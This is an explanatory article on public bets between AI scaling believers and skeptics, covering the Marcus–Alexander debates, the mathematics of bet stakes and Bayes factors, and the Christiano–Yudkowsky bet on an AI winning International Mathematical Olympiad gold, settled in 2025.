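# Public bets between believers in AI scaling and skeptics of deep learning, 2021 to 2026

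## What were the two sides arguing about, and how can a bet test it?

Since 2021, researchers and writers have bet in public on what artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do by a given date. Some staked money, and others only their reputation as forecasters. Most of them disagreed about deep learning, the method behind nearly all recent AI. In deep learning, engineers train a neural network, a program made of many simple units connected by adjustable numbers called parameters. They show the network examples and change the parameters until its errors shrink. Scaling proponents expect larger networks, more data and more computing power, along with ordinary engineering, to fix most of the failures that remain. Skeptics expect some of these failures to persist until people build AI on different principles.

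The argument sharpened over two language models, networks that learn to predict the next word of a text. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019, with 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3 in May 2020, with 175 billion. The two had nearly the same design, so comparing them came close to testing the effect of size alone.

### The scaling hypothesis

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published "scaling laws" for language models. A model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next word, fell along a smooth curve as they increased the model's size, data and computing power. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, according to a passage that the skeptic Gary Marcus quoted in Fortune (2025).

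The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), used one of these curves to look ahead:

loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

Here C is the amount of computation used in training, in petaflop/s-days (one is a day of computing at 10^15 operations per second). GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, for which the formula gives a loss of about 1.73. A thousand times as much computation would lower the loss by 28%, to about 1.24. The formula doesn't predict which abilities would come with that lower loss. Gwern raised this question and answered that he didn't know and knew of no one who did.

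The scaling hypothesis is a claim about those abilities. In Gwern's strong form, once researchers have an architecture that works at any size, they can train larger networks, and more sophisticated behavior will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on so many varied tasks. The argument rests on what it takes to predict text. A program that guesses at random needs 8 bits to pin down each character. Learning which letters are common brings this to about 5 bits, and learning to spell brings it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits the sentences begin to make sense. People need about 0.7. The errors that make up the remaining gap are rare and hard to avoid. A model that always matches "she" to a woman's name gains less than 0.02 bits per character over one that guesses. Other errors concern whether ice cream in a freezer melts, or whether a character who died ten sentences ago can speak. A network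 that keeps lowering its loss must eventually get these right, and it can't do so by memorizing. The internet holds more sums, for example, than any network can store, so past some size a general method of adding takes less storage than the individual answers.

Gwern had long found this argument too neat, since success might have required more text than exists, or the networks might have stopped improving while they were still poor. GPT-3 changed his mind because he had expected the curve to flatten by about 100 billion parameters, and it did not. In May 2022, he reported in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that the curves still had not flattened.

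He also described a weak version, which he attributed to the AI laboratory DeepMind. It holds that researchers must still invent the right algorithms piece by piece, but that each piece will improve with size. Someone who holds this version agrees with the skeptics that new ideas are needed and with the proponents that scale matters a great deal, so the two camps are less clearly divided than their quarrels make them seem.

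### The skeptics' case

Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, has argued the skeptics' side most persistently, often with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist there. Marcus set out the general case in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022). He argued that scale improves the prediction of words, which is not comprehension. He also argued that the scaling laws are observed regularities rather than laws of nature, and may stop holding, as Moore's law for computer chips arguably did.

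Marcus's main complaint was that deep learning is unreliable on cases far from its training examples, though it works well when rough results are enough, as in tagging holiday photographs. He described a Tesla in self-driving mode that failed to recognize either a person in the middle of the road or the stop sign the person was holding, so the driver had to take over. He contrasted such systems with algebra. Anyone who knows that x = y + 2 can find x for any value of y, including values they have never seen, because the rule operates on symbols and does not depend on resemblance to past cases. Marcus therefore favored hybrids that combine neural networks with explicit manipulation of symbols.

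Compositionality, the ability to understand a whole from its parts and how they relate, is closely tied to this. "Astronaut rides horse" and "horse rides astronaut" contain the same words but describe different scenes. In *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?*, Marcus (2022) called compositionality his touchstone for AI and said it was the main thing he meant when he wrote of a wall.

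Marcus's claims did not imply that larger models would bring no gains. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, which looks back on his Nautilus essay, he granted that scaling had "undeniably helped". His position is therefore harder to test than the slogan about a wall suggests, because a better model is not by itself evidence against it.

### The dispute over GPT-2 and GPT-3

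Marcus began by reporting, in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (The Gradient, January 2020), how GPT-2 completed simple sentences. For two trophies on a table plus one more, it gave a total of five. For four plates with one cookie on each, it gave 24 cookies. It correctly gave Greek as the language of someone raised in Athens, but was right for only one of five smaller places he tried. He concluded that an approach with so much money and data behind it had failed a fair test, and that it was time to consider investing in others.

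OpenAI released GPT-3 four months later but did not give Marcus and Davis access, so a colleague ran their prompts. In one, a person with a bad cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead." In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, Marcus and Davis (2020) anticipated the reply that a different wording would have produced the right answer, and they had found one that did. They objected that a user cannot know in advance which wording will work.

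By 2022 OpenAI had newer versions of GPT-3, and people retried the old prompts on them. The blog post *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022) reports that GPT-3 had once given a string of absurd explanations for a meaningless statistical correlation, but now gave the same sensible reply every time. The post raises the possibility that OpenAI was patching known failures. That June, the blogger Scott Alexander published a broader re-test, *My Bet*, on Astral Codex Ten. Of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, the newer model passed between five and seven, depending on how strictly he marked. Of six that the original GPT-3 had failed, he credited it with four and a half. He also tried similar questions with altered details, and found no sign that OpenAI had inserted Marcus's examples by hand. Alexander saw a cycle in which critics show that a model fails at something said to require real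 intelligence, a bigger model does it a year or two later, and the critics find something harder.

Marcus answered within a day in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* He agreed that many individual examples had been fixed but said the underlying weaknesses remained, since the models still lacked any internal model of the world and anyone could still break them with new questions. Davis added that Alexander had re-tested only the questions the old version got wrong, so he could not have noticed any that the new version had started to get wrong. This is a serious flaw because GPT-3's answers varied from one attempt to the next, and a model that got every question right half the time would appear to fix half its failures on a second try without having improved. Davis was meanwhile re-running the whole 2020 set, and found a smaller gain, with some answers getting worse. The improvement was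 probably real, since Marcus himself accepted that the chance of a correct answer had risen, but Alexander's scores overstate it.

Marcus and Alexander largely agreed on what the next model would do, so more examples could not have settled their dispute. Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis could find many errors in GPT-4 within a day of getting access. Alexander declined in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* because he also expected them to find many. He said he was close to 50-50 on whether scaling up simple networks produces the ability to model the world, but he objected that Marcus treated the question as nearly closed. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the division as one of emphasis. He said that he and Alexander were more impressed by GPT-3's abilities, while Marcus, Davis, the psychologist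 Steven Pinker and the writer Douglas Hofstadter were more impressed by its blunders.

Alexander then gave probabilities for five statements of his own. He gave a 40% chance that the first artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine that can reason about as broadly as a person) would come from systems like GPT-3 with no further "paradigm shift", which leaves 60% for some deeper change. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus put the chance that such a change was needed at 90%. He put the chance that symbols would have to be involved at 80%, and read Alexander as giving that 34%. These gaps are real but smaller than the tone of the essays suggests. Marcus accepted two of the five statements as bets. He found another too vague, because a "deep-learning-based" model might also be a hybrid of the kind he favored.

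### How a bet works

A usable bet needs a claim, a deadline, resolution criteria (the written conditions that decide who has won), and someone to judge whether events have met them. Turning a broad claim into a test with a definite result is called operationalization, and it is usually the hard part. For example, "AI understands composition" is too vague to bet on, but people can bet on whether at least one picture in ten shows the bell on the llama's tail. They may still disagree about whether the object in a picture is a bell.

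The stakes determine how confident each bettor has to be. Suppose Ann bets that a new bridge will open by June, and Ben bets that it will not. Ann puts up $10, Ben puts up $90, and the winner takes it all. If the probability of opening is p, Ann gains $90 with probability p and loses $10 with probability 1 − p, so her average gain is

90p − 10(1 − p) = 100p − 10

This is zero when p is 10%, the break-even probability, which equals her stake divided by the total. Ann should accept if she thinks the chance is above 10%, and Ben should accept if he thinks it is below. Suppose Ann believes the chance is 20% and Ben believes it is 5%. Ann expects to lose this bet four times out of five, but by their own estimates she gains $10 on average and Ben gains $5. If the bridge opens on time, Ann will have won a bet on an event she thought unlikely, without having made a mistake.

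A bet therefore shows only whether a person's probability estimate is above or below the break-even point. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (2024), Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, told readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the ten-to-one stakes of their bet.

When forecasters publish their probabilities, an observer can compare them using the Bayes factor, which is the probability one forecaster gave to what happened divided by the probability the other gave. If the bridge opens, the factor is 20% ÷ 5% = 4 in Ann's favor. The base-2 logarithm of the factor gives the score in bits, so Ann earns 2 bits. If the bridge does not open, the factor is 95% ÷ 80%, or about 1.19, in Ben's favor, and he earns about a quarter of a bit. The imbalance is fair because both of them expected the bridge to be late, so a delay is only weak evidence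 that Ben's forecast was better.

One result still depends a good deal on luck, so a single bridge could not show whether Ann or Ben understood construction better. If each repeated their forecast for twenty bridges and four opened on time, as Ann would expect, she would score 8 bits and Ben 4. If only one opened on time, she would score 2 bits and Ben nearly 5.

### The main bets

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, used this measure for his bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI. The bet was about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest of six problems for school students. Both thought an AI was unlikely to win a gold medal by 2025, with Christiano putting the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16%. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) called the winnings "epistemic credit".

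Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how suddenly powerful AI would arrive and how predictable the path to it would be. Their bet was not between a believer and a skeptic, since Christiano already gave a 25% chance of transformative AI by 2040, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. He also noted that he and Yudkowsky were hopeful about similar methods for proving theorems.

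The table also includes offers that mattered to the debate. Marcus offered a bet to Elon Musk, who had said that AGI by 2029 was more likely than not. The forecasters Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered one to anyone who expected AGI soon, and the prediction-market page *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* records its terms. The source for a smaller wager on the Olympiad is azsantosk's *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* (2023). Alexander announced the end of his bet with Vitor, a reader, in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025).

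| Made | Parties | Claim | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021, restated early 2022 | Yudkowsky (higher probability) and Christiano (lower) | An AI reaches gold-medal level at the IMO | 2025 contest | Yudkowsky won; Christiano confirmed it |
| April 2022 | Barnett and Besiroglu, offer to people expecting AGI soon | No more than one of a list of AI milestones occurs | 1 January 2026 | Deadline passed |
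| Mid-2022 | Marcus, offer to Musk | No AGI by 2029 | 2029 | Musk did not take it up |
| June 2022 | Alexander and Vitor | An image model draws at least three of five complex scenes correctly | 1 June 2025 | Alexander won |
| June 2022 | Alexander and Marcus | The first AGI needs no added symbolic system; it needs no paradigm shift at all | None | Open |
| May 2023 | azsantosk and Michael Vassar | An AI wins IMO gold | By 2026 | AI systems reached gold level in July 2025 |
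| December 2024 | Brundage (yes) and Marcus (no) | AI can do at least eight of ten listed tasks | End of 2027 | Open |

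## What did Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky bet about the Mathematical Olympiad?

The Olympiad bet grew out of an argument about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from one technology among many to transforming the world. In a 2018 essay called "Takeoff Speeds", Christiano predicted a fairly gradual takeoff, in which world output would double over some four-year period before it doubled in a single year. On September 14, 2021, Yudkowsky wrote a scathing commentary on the essay in an online chat, and the two then argued until after midnight. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2021), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published the transcript on November 22. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts a similar debate in 2008 between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to arrive gradually, as the Agricultural and Industrial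 Revolutions did.

### Smooth or abrupt progress

Christiano based his argument on competition. He argued that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will build a slightly weaker one that is already very valuable. He expected companies to be investing trillions of dollars by then, so they would have found the easy improvements and a small team could not suddenly overtake them. In the transcript, when he and Yudkowsky discuss what would count against this view, Christiano says he is surprised when research produces something worth far more than its budget.

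Yudkowsky answered that a machine with 95% of the technology may have less than 10% of the effect. Chimpanzees have nearly all the human brain's machinery but have not built spaceships. A nuclear chain reaction dies out if each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average, but keeps growing if it produces 1.001. He also thought regulation would stop early AI from adding much to the economy. He therefore expected economic growth to stay near its usual rate until a far more capable system appeared and killed everyone.

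Christiano and Yudkowsky could not settle the matter by looking at past cases such as AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a champion of the board game Go in 2016. In a follow-up conversation that Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky published, Christiano first estimated that DeepMind's Go programs were five or six years ahead of the earlier trend, then revised this to about ten. He granted that this was a big jump, but said that few people had ever invested in Go, so a large laboratory could easily overtake them. He expected such jumps to become rarer as a field attracts more money. Yudkowsky replied that the decisive invention might also come from a neglected part of a well-funded field.

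Christiano was closer than Yudkowsky to the scaling proponents. He described deep learning as an industry growing in an increasingly predictable way. Yudkowsky did not expect AGI to come from adding more layers to existing networks, and thought it would take at least one more big insight, and perhaps two to four. Even so, he gave an AI better odds at the Olympiad than Christiano did.

### The search for a question

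Christiano wanted a bet because Yudkowsky kept saying that events surprise people who hold views like Christiano's. In the comments under the transcript that Yudkowsky posted on the forum LessWrong, Christiano offered to bet on any topic in AI, science or technology that Yudkowsky chose. He said that making predictions in advance would guard against his own hindsight.

Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find a bet because both expected the next few years to look much like the last few. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who joined the discussion, suggested choosing a set of performance measures and betting on how many would rise above their trend. Yudkowsky thought this would fail because both men would simply extend the trend lines. He expected published measures to stay on trend partly because researchers work to improve whatever they measure.

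They considered betting on the income of Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. Christiano expected it to start below $10 million a year and then roughly double every year, while Yudkowsky was open to almost any path. But neither would have been surprised if Codex had stagnated, and income is a poor measure of usefulness when competitors push prices down. They also considered betting on whether the world economy would grow by 10% in one year before AI ended the world. Christiano thought this very likely, but Yudkowsky could win only if the world ended, when it would be too late for him to get credit.

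In a later session, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky looked for events that would suggest whose view was right. Yudkowsky said that a $10 trillion training run, or ordinary good programmers earning $20 million a year, would favor Christiano's view. Neither man expected these events, so their absence would not count against Christiano. Christiano said that a tenfold drop within a year in the computing power needed for machine translation would count significantly against his own view. Yudkowsky doubted that companies would publish the figures needed to check.

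Yudkowsky also suggested betting on a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Christiano gave a one in three chance that a proof would come before world output was growing by a sustained 7% a year. Yudkowsky gave a 40% to 65% chance of a proof before the end of the world, depending on how much time was left, so the gap was modest. Christiano then decided that a proof would not surprise him much.

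### From 1% to 8%

The Olympiad came up in the comments in November 2021. Yudkowsky suspected that automated theorem proving needed one key idea, as Go had, and not only more investment. He wrote that he would not be surprised at all by shocking results in 2023 and a win at the Olympiad in 2024. Christiano said that a win in 2024 would surprise him "at something like the 1% level". He soon raised his estimate to perhaps 2%, and gave less than 4% for a win by the end of 2025. He agreed that the field had received little money and that easy gains remained, but he did not expect those gains to be enough for a gold medal.

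A reader mentioned that Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts, gave AI about an 8% chance of succeeding by 2025, with a median date of 2039. Yudkowsky thought 8% was too low and put the probability at 16% or more. He later described this as doubling the Metaculus forecast, and said he would have to look into the subject before saying how much higher he would go. He said Christiano's estimate of 1% made him nervous and had moved his considered view somewhat, but he kept to 16% because he thought they should compare their first estimates.

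Yudkowsky also asked how far ahead anyone can know that AI will *not* do something. He had once asked a group of prominent AI researchers to name the least impressive thing that AI definitely could not do within two years. Only one answered, naming Winograd schemas, puzzles about which noun a pronoun refers to. That researcher was right, but AI solved them the year after. Yudkowsky concluded that such forecasts are reliable for about two years. Christiano replied that the limit depends on how long and steady the trend is, and that theorem proving had hardly any trend to go by. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025, less than four years after this exchange.

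Christiano, who had competed in the Olympiad in 2008, assumed from memory that a machine would usually need to solve five of the six problems to win gold, if it got no credit for incomplete solutions. He then looked up the problems and medal cutoffs from 2011 to 2020 and found more years than he remembered in which four problems would have been enough. Each problem is worth seven points, so four complete solutions earn 28, which wins gold when the cutoff is 28 or lower.

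He also found that some problems were much easier for a machine than for a person. A program can turn many geometry problems into algebraic equations and solve them mechanically, and standard procedures also work for some inequalities and equations. Christiano imagined a very impressive theorem prover taking each contest and judged the contests as follows.

| Gold for a very good prover | Contests | Main reasons |
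|---|---|---|
| Seems possible | 2011, 2015 | It can miss two problems, and one or both of the hardest might yield to brute force |
| Tough but possible | 2012, 2017, 2018, 2019 | It can miss one or two, but several look hard |
| Unlikely | 2013, 2014, 2016, 2020 | It can miss only one, and at least two look hard |

A developer would also have four attempts, from 2022 to 2025. If two contests in ten are easy for machines, the chance that at least one of four is easy is

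1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59%

Christiano also noted that a modest early success might be good enough publicity for DeepMind or OpenAI to make a serious effort. He said he felt bad about his 4% and deserved to lose some points for it, and that other people's higher estimates had probably influenced him too. His new figure for a gold medal was 8%, the same as Metaculus's.

Christiano's revision from 4% to 8% halved what he stood to lose. Yudkowsky's 16% was four times the original estimate, which would have made a gold medal worth 2 bits, but only twice the revised one, which made it worth 1. The original gap was larger partly because Christiano had misremembered the medal cutoffs, an error unrelated to how AI develops.

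### The hardest problem

Christiano's real intuition was that machines would fail to solve the hardest Olympiad problems, especially those that fit no standard method. He kept his 4% estimate for a separate prediction, that an AI built before one of the four contests would solve that contest's hardest problem. He would have preferred to pick the problem after seeing the exam, but thought it better to commit to a rule. He would use problem 6 unless it was geometry, or unless it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement). In either case, he would use problem 3.

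Readers of *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, the February 2022 post in which Christiano restated the bet, objected from opposite directions. One pointed out that the organizers choose problems that are hard for people. A program that can write an expression as a sum of squares could, for instance, prove the inequality in Problem 3 of 2005 in one line. This reader thought an AI was more likely to solve the hardest problem than to win a gold medal. Christiano largely accepted the point. He guessed that there was perhaps a 10% chance that such an inequality would be the hardest problem in one of the four years, and a 50% chance that a serious effort would then solve it. Those guesses alone imply a 5% chance, more than his stated 4%.

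Another reader, who had served on the jury of a similar contest, the Romanian Master of Mathematics, thought the gold medal was a much easier target than the hardest problem. By this reader's count, all five of the easier problems in 2015 were of types that a specialized program might handle. Such a program could have scored 35 points without coming close to solving problem 6. According to both objections, both tests depend on which problems the organizers pick. Yudkowsky never gave a number for the hardest problem, so he and Christiano bet only on the gold medal.

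### Why Yudkowsky rejected the open-source condition

The bet's definition came from the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposed contest for AI systems that write proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. Under the contest's draft rules, the AI had the same time as a human contestant, 4.5 hours for each set of three problems, with no limit on computing power. It got no partial credit, could not search the internet, and had to produce proofs that Lean could check within ten minutes. Its developers had to release it as open source before the first day of the Olympiad.

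Yudkowsky refused this last condition as soon as he noticed it. A company might build a machine that could win gold and keep the program to itself, and his forecast would then fail even though he had been right about what AI could do. He said he was predicting that the technical ability would exist by the end of 2025, not that anyone would make it public. Christiano had no objection, since he did not expect developers to publish their models either.

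Dropping the open-source rule was sensible, and it mattered. In a July online discussion, members of the Lean community (2025) remarked that nobody was claiming the new gold-level systems met the Grand Challenge's conditions, since they were not open source. But the bet was still somewhat loose without the rule. Yudkowsky had said the ability would need to exist by the end of 2025, and developers might demonstrate it on past problems that the AI had not trained on. Christiano's restatement required an AI built before one of the contests and working under the Grand Challenge's time limits. A system completed in the autumn of 2025 could have met Yudkowsky's version but not Christiano's.

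### How much credit was at stake

Christiano restated the bet because OpenAI had just announced a theorem prover that solved two Olympiad problems and many from easier American contests. He kept his figures unchanged and invited Yudkowsky to raise his within a few weeks. With a higher number, Yudkowsky would gain more if he was right and lose more if he was wrong. After an exchange of emails, Christiano took Yudkowsky's forecast to be exactly 16%.

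If an AI won gold, the Bayes factor would be

16% ÷ 8% = 2, or 1 bit for Yudkowsky

If none did, it would be

92% ÷ 84% ≈ 1.10, or about 0.13 bits for Christiano

By his own probabilities, each man expected a small average gain, 0.05 bits for Yudkowsky and 0.04 for Christiano. A reader translated the bet into play money, with both men starting with 1,000 units and Christiano staking 333 against Yudkowsky's 37. Yudkowsky would end with twice as much as Christiano if an AI won gold, and Christiano would end with about 8% more than Yudkowsky if none did.

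The credit was small because both thought a gold medal unlikely. Another reader had suggested finding an event that Yudkowsky thought would probably happen and Christiano thought would not. Yudkowsky replied that it would be very hard to find anything in the next five years that he thought 75% likely and Christiano thought 25% likely. Christiano would also have preferred Yudkowsky's forecast to be the more unusual one. One commenter believed that most people working in deep learning would give a probability above 16%, though Christiano guessed that most academics in AI would side with him. A reader opened a play-money prediction market on the question, and the price was at 58% at one point before a single trader pushed it down to 40%. The market is weak evidence because one person could move it so far, but it suggests that 16% was not an unusually high forecast.

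Christiano first wrote that an observer who had trusted the two men equally should give Yudkowsky twice the weight if an AI won a gold medal. A commenter objected that this was far too strong, since neither man had spent much effort on the question. The commenter would have multiplied Yudkowsky's weight by about 1.05, an update of 0.07 bits instead of 1. The commenter also thought the update should depend on more than whether an AI won. For example, a gold medal in 2022 should count for more than one in 2025.

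Christiano replied that his figure came from treating the two men as competing forecasters and updating their weights by the usual formula. He then gave two reasons for a smaller change. The bet compared a few hours of thought by each man, while observers wanted to compare their wider theories of AI. Observers also had other evidence about both men, which was not independent of this result. He moved the doubling to a footnote and agreed that it was unreasonable as advice.

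The objection is right. The Bayes factor correctly compares the 16% and 8% forecasts, but the first was a doubled Metaculus forecast and the second was hastily revised up from 4%. Neither number followed closely from a theory of takeoff, so the result could provide little evidence about whose theory was better.

### What Christiano said he would learn from losing

Christiano also said how a gold medal would change his views. He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. He would raise his probability of a hard, or abrupt, takeoff from 30% to 50%, because a win would suggest that engineering effort and people's choices of what to work on limit progress more than the steady growth of models does. It would also suggest that he was too sure of his picture of the future in general. A silver or bronze medal would not change his views, since he gave that outcome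 a probability of about 20%. A gold medal without the hardest problem would shift his views in the same direction as a full win, but less.

These changes are about as large as the credit he offered Yudkowsky. Going from 25% to 40% doubles the odds, from 1:3 to 2:3, and going from 30% to 50% multiplies them by about 2.3. They also determine how much he should have learned if no AI won. His present probability has to equal the average of his two possible later ones, weighted by how likely each is:

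25% = 8% × 40% + 92% × *x*

This makes *x* about 23.7%, so four years without a gold medal should have lowered his estimate by little more than one percentage point. The same calculation lowers his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to about 28%.

Christiano called the bet mostly a test of one intuition about a field in which he had never worked. He thought it had little bearing on the nature of intelligence, because he and Yudkowsky favored similar methods for proving theorems. It also could not show whether extending trends is a good way to forecast, because there was almost no trend to extend. The main claims of "Takeoff Speeds" concern progress in crowded fields and heavy investment in profitable ones, and theorem proving was neither. Christiano wrote that many other questions would have tested those claims, but that he and Yudkowsky had not found one they disagreed on.

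## How was the Olympiad bet settled, and what did the gold medal show?

In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that its AI had solved four of the six problems from that month's Olympiad in Bath, England. The AI scored 28 of 42 points, enough for a silver medal. Four complete solutions had been enough for gold in some earlier years, but not in 2024.

DeepMind used two specialized systems. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, and AlphaGeometry 2 solves geometry problems in a notation that Google designed for them. According to the company's description, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, people first translated the problems into formal language by hand. The systems then solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on the others, far longer than the students had.

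### Was the hardest problem solved in 2024?

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, reviewed the proofs shortly before the 2025 contest. AlphaGeometry 2 solved problem 4, the only geometry problem. AlphaProof solved problems 1, 2 and 6 but not 3 and 5, both in combinatorics. Problem 6 drew the most attention because almost no students solved it. It asked contestants to show that any function with one given property must also have another. A person would build up to the answer by proving a series of general facts about such functions. AlphaProof instead applied the given property repeatedly in a long, tedious case analysis. Its proof doesn't look like any of the seven solutions in the organizers' guide for graders.

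Problem 6 did not count for Christiano's separate 4% forecast about the hardest problem. In 2024 problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so his rule made an exception and selected problem 3. AlphaProof's long analysis of cases shows why the exception made sense. The system's attempt would probably have exceeded the time limit as well.

Yudkowsky got no credit for the silver medal. Christiano later called the result "a pretty good match" for what he had thought a machine could do. He had expected machines to first solve the easiest problems, geometry, and some standard kinds of algebra, and he estimated that these would be enough for gold in 10% to 20% of years.

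### What would count in 2025

The bet's play-money market on Manifold, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, would resolve to yes if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. In the comments, traders argued about whether a new model's result on old problems should count. One wanted to count OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini if it earned gold on the 2024 problems and OpenAI could confirm that the model had never seen them. Another, Eric Neyman, objected that the bet required an AI built before the contest it was tried on. Christiano agreed and said he would now judge only by the 2025 Olympiad.

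Shortly before that contest, Christiano set out his conditions in a comment on the market. He would concede if there was a credible public announcement that an AI built before July 15, 2025 had solved enough of that year's problems for a gold medal, without counting partial credit. The AI could write its proofs in ordinary language or in any formal one. People could translate the problems into formal language as long as the translation would not help a human contestant. If a problem asked for a number, the AI had to find it and prove it was right.

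Some of the conditions were meant to stop a developer from trying many times and reporting only the success. The developer had to write the software, build the computer cluster and choose the settings before the contest. A company could not enter a hundred systems and report whichever won gold, or run one system a hundred times for 4.5 hours each. It could divide its computing power among a hundred approaches if an automatic rule chose the final answer. A hundred companies could make separate attempts, and a single success would settle the bet. This helped Yudkowsky, because each additional company made it more likely that one would succeed by luck.

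The AI had 4.5 hours for each day's three problems. Christiano also decided that if a company reported times only for the problems its system had solved, he would assume the system had divided its time equally among the problems it had not yet solved. If it solved one problem almost at once, it would have 2.25 hours for each of the other two, and a solution to either would count only if it took no longer than that.

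Christiano expected companies to grade their own proofs. He would accept their marks if they looked defensible, and he did not want to argue over whether a proof deserved six points or seven.

The deadline caused the most confusion. Yudkowsky's forecast ran to the end of 2025, while Christiano's 8% was for an AI built before one of the contests. Christiano said he would have given about 10% if developers could keep attempting the 2025 problems until the end of the year. He would have given a much higher figure if they could use any past Olympiad at any time. With the 10% figure, a gold medal would have earned Yudkowsky less credit:

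log₂(16% ÷ 10%) ≈ 0.68 bits, instead of 1 bit

Christiano would not love it if Yudkowsky claimed victory because of an attempt late in 2025, but he would not think it crazy. In his view, they would have been predicting different events.

Christiano's first reaction in 2021 had been that a gold medal by 2025 was out of reach, which he later called a classic case of overestimating how hard the tasks in one's own field are. He had raised his estimate that same week without seeing any progress in AI, so he did not think one could learn much about forecasting AI from this mistake. But he conceded, before any AI had won gold, that public progress in AI mathematics since 2021 had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected, much faster than his central forecast.

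### Two gold-level scores

The contest took place on July 15 and 16 in Queensland, Australia. OpenAI announced its result on July 19 and Google DeepMind on July 21. Each company's AI solved problems 1 to 5 but not problem 6, and scored 35 of 42 points, exactly the cutoff for gold. Five students had perfect scores, according to AFP's *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (2025).

Google and OpenAI both used reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The models read the official problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the students' time limits and without the internet or other tools. Google used an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, which explores several possible solutions at once and combines them. OpenAI used an experimental model that it did not plan to release for several months.

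OpenAI chose three former Olympiad medalists to grade its proofs. They marked each proof independently and then agreed on a score. The Olympiad's coordinators graded Google's proofs, and the Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the result. Ernest Davis, Marcus's frequent co-author, thought Google's proofs could go into a textbook with little editing, but he compared OpenAI's to an informal talk by someone who is not very good at giving them.

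OpenAI's announcement started a quarrel over its timing, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) describes in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. Mikhail Samin, a critic of the company, said that AI companies working with the organizers had agreed on July 16 to wait until at least July 28, so that attention would stay on the students. OpenAI, which was not part of that group, published its result after the closing ceremony but before the closing party. *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, a discussion on LessWrong, quotes a coordinator for problem 6 who said the jury and coordinators generally found this "rude and inappropriate".

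Noam Brown of OpenAI replied that the organizers had invited the company only to a formal contest in Lean, which it had declined because it was working on reasoning in ordinary language. He said OpenAI had waited until after the ceremony, as a member of the Olympiad's board had asked. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said his company had held back its result at the board's request and had since received permission to publish. Mowshowitz concluded that OpenAI had broken no agreement but had failed to honor the competition properly and had missed a chance to have its result verified.

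The quarrel did not affect the bet. Christiano had agreed to accept a company's own grading, and Google's official score would have been enough without OpenAI's. More seriously, AFP (2025) reported that the organizers could not check how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had helped. The bet set no limit on computing power, but human help would have mattered, and everyone had to trust the companies on that point.

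The mathematician Terence Tao warned more generally that students who might not reliably win bronze under normal conditions could win gold if their team leader gave them several days, rewrote the problems, offered hints, let them work together, or submitted only the best of six solutions. The leader could also withdraw quietly if nobody solved anything. Tao said he would not comment on results whose methods the companies had not disclosed in advance.

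Christiano's conditions had already dealt with much of this. They limited the time, controlled how people could reword the problems, and did not let people pick the best of many attempts. They did allow the AI to work on many approaches in parallel, which is roughly what Tao's cooperating team does. They also did not stop a company from withdrawing quietly if its AI failed. The conditions were good enough for a bet about whether any AI could win gold, but they would be much less useful for comparing different companies' models.

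### The concession

When OpenAI announced its result, the price on the bet's market rose to 93%. A reader of *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* commented that the announcement probably did not yet meet the bet's standards but looked close to a win for Yudkowsky. A later commenter wrote that the market had resolved to yes "with Paul [Christiano] confirming". That comment does not give a date, quote Christiano, or mention Yudkowsky, whose agreement the market did not require.

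Mowshowitz thought the result was "not super clear cut" because Christiano had mainly doubted that an AI would solve the hardest problem. Christiano's rule made problem 6 the hardest in 2025 because it was combinatorics, and neither company's model solved it. But the two men had bet only on the gold medal, so Yudkowsky earned his one bit.

Christiano had promised to change his views on AI timelines and takeoff if he lost, but his post has no later note saying whether he did. Mowshowitz pointed out that part of the promise was out of date by July 2025. Christiano had named a 40% chance of transformative AI by 2040, but by then many people gave a 40% chance of it by around 2029.

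### A general model instead of a theorem prover

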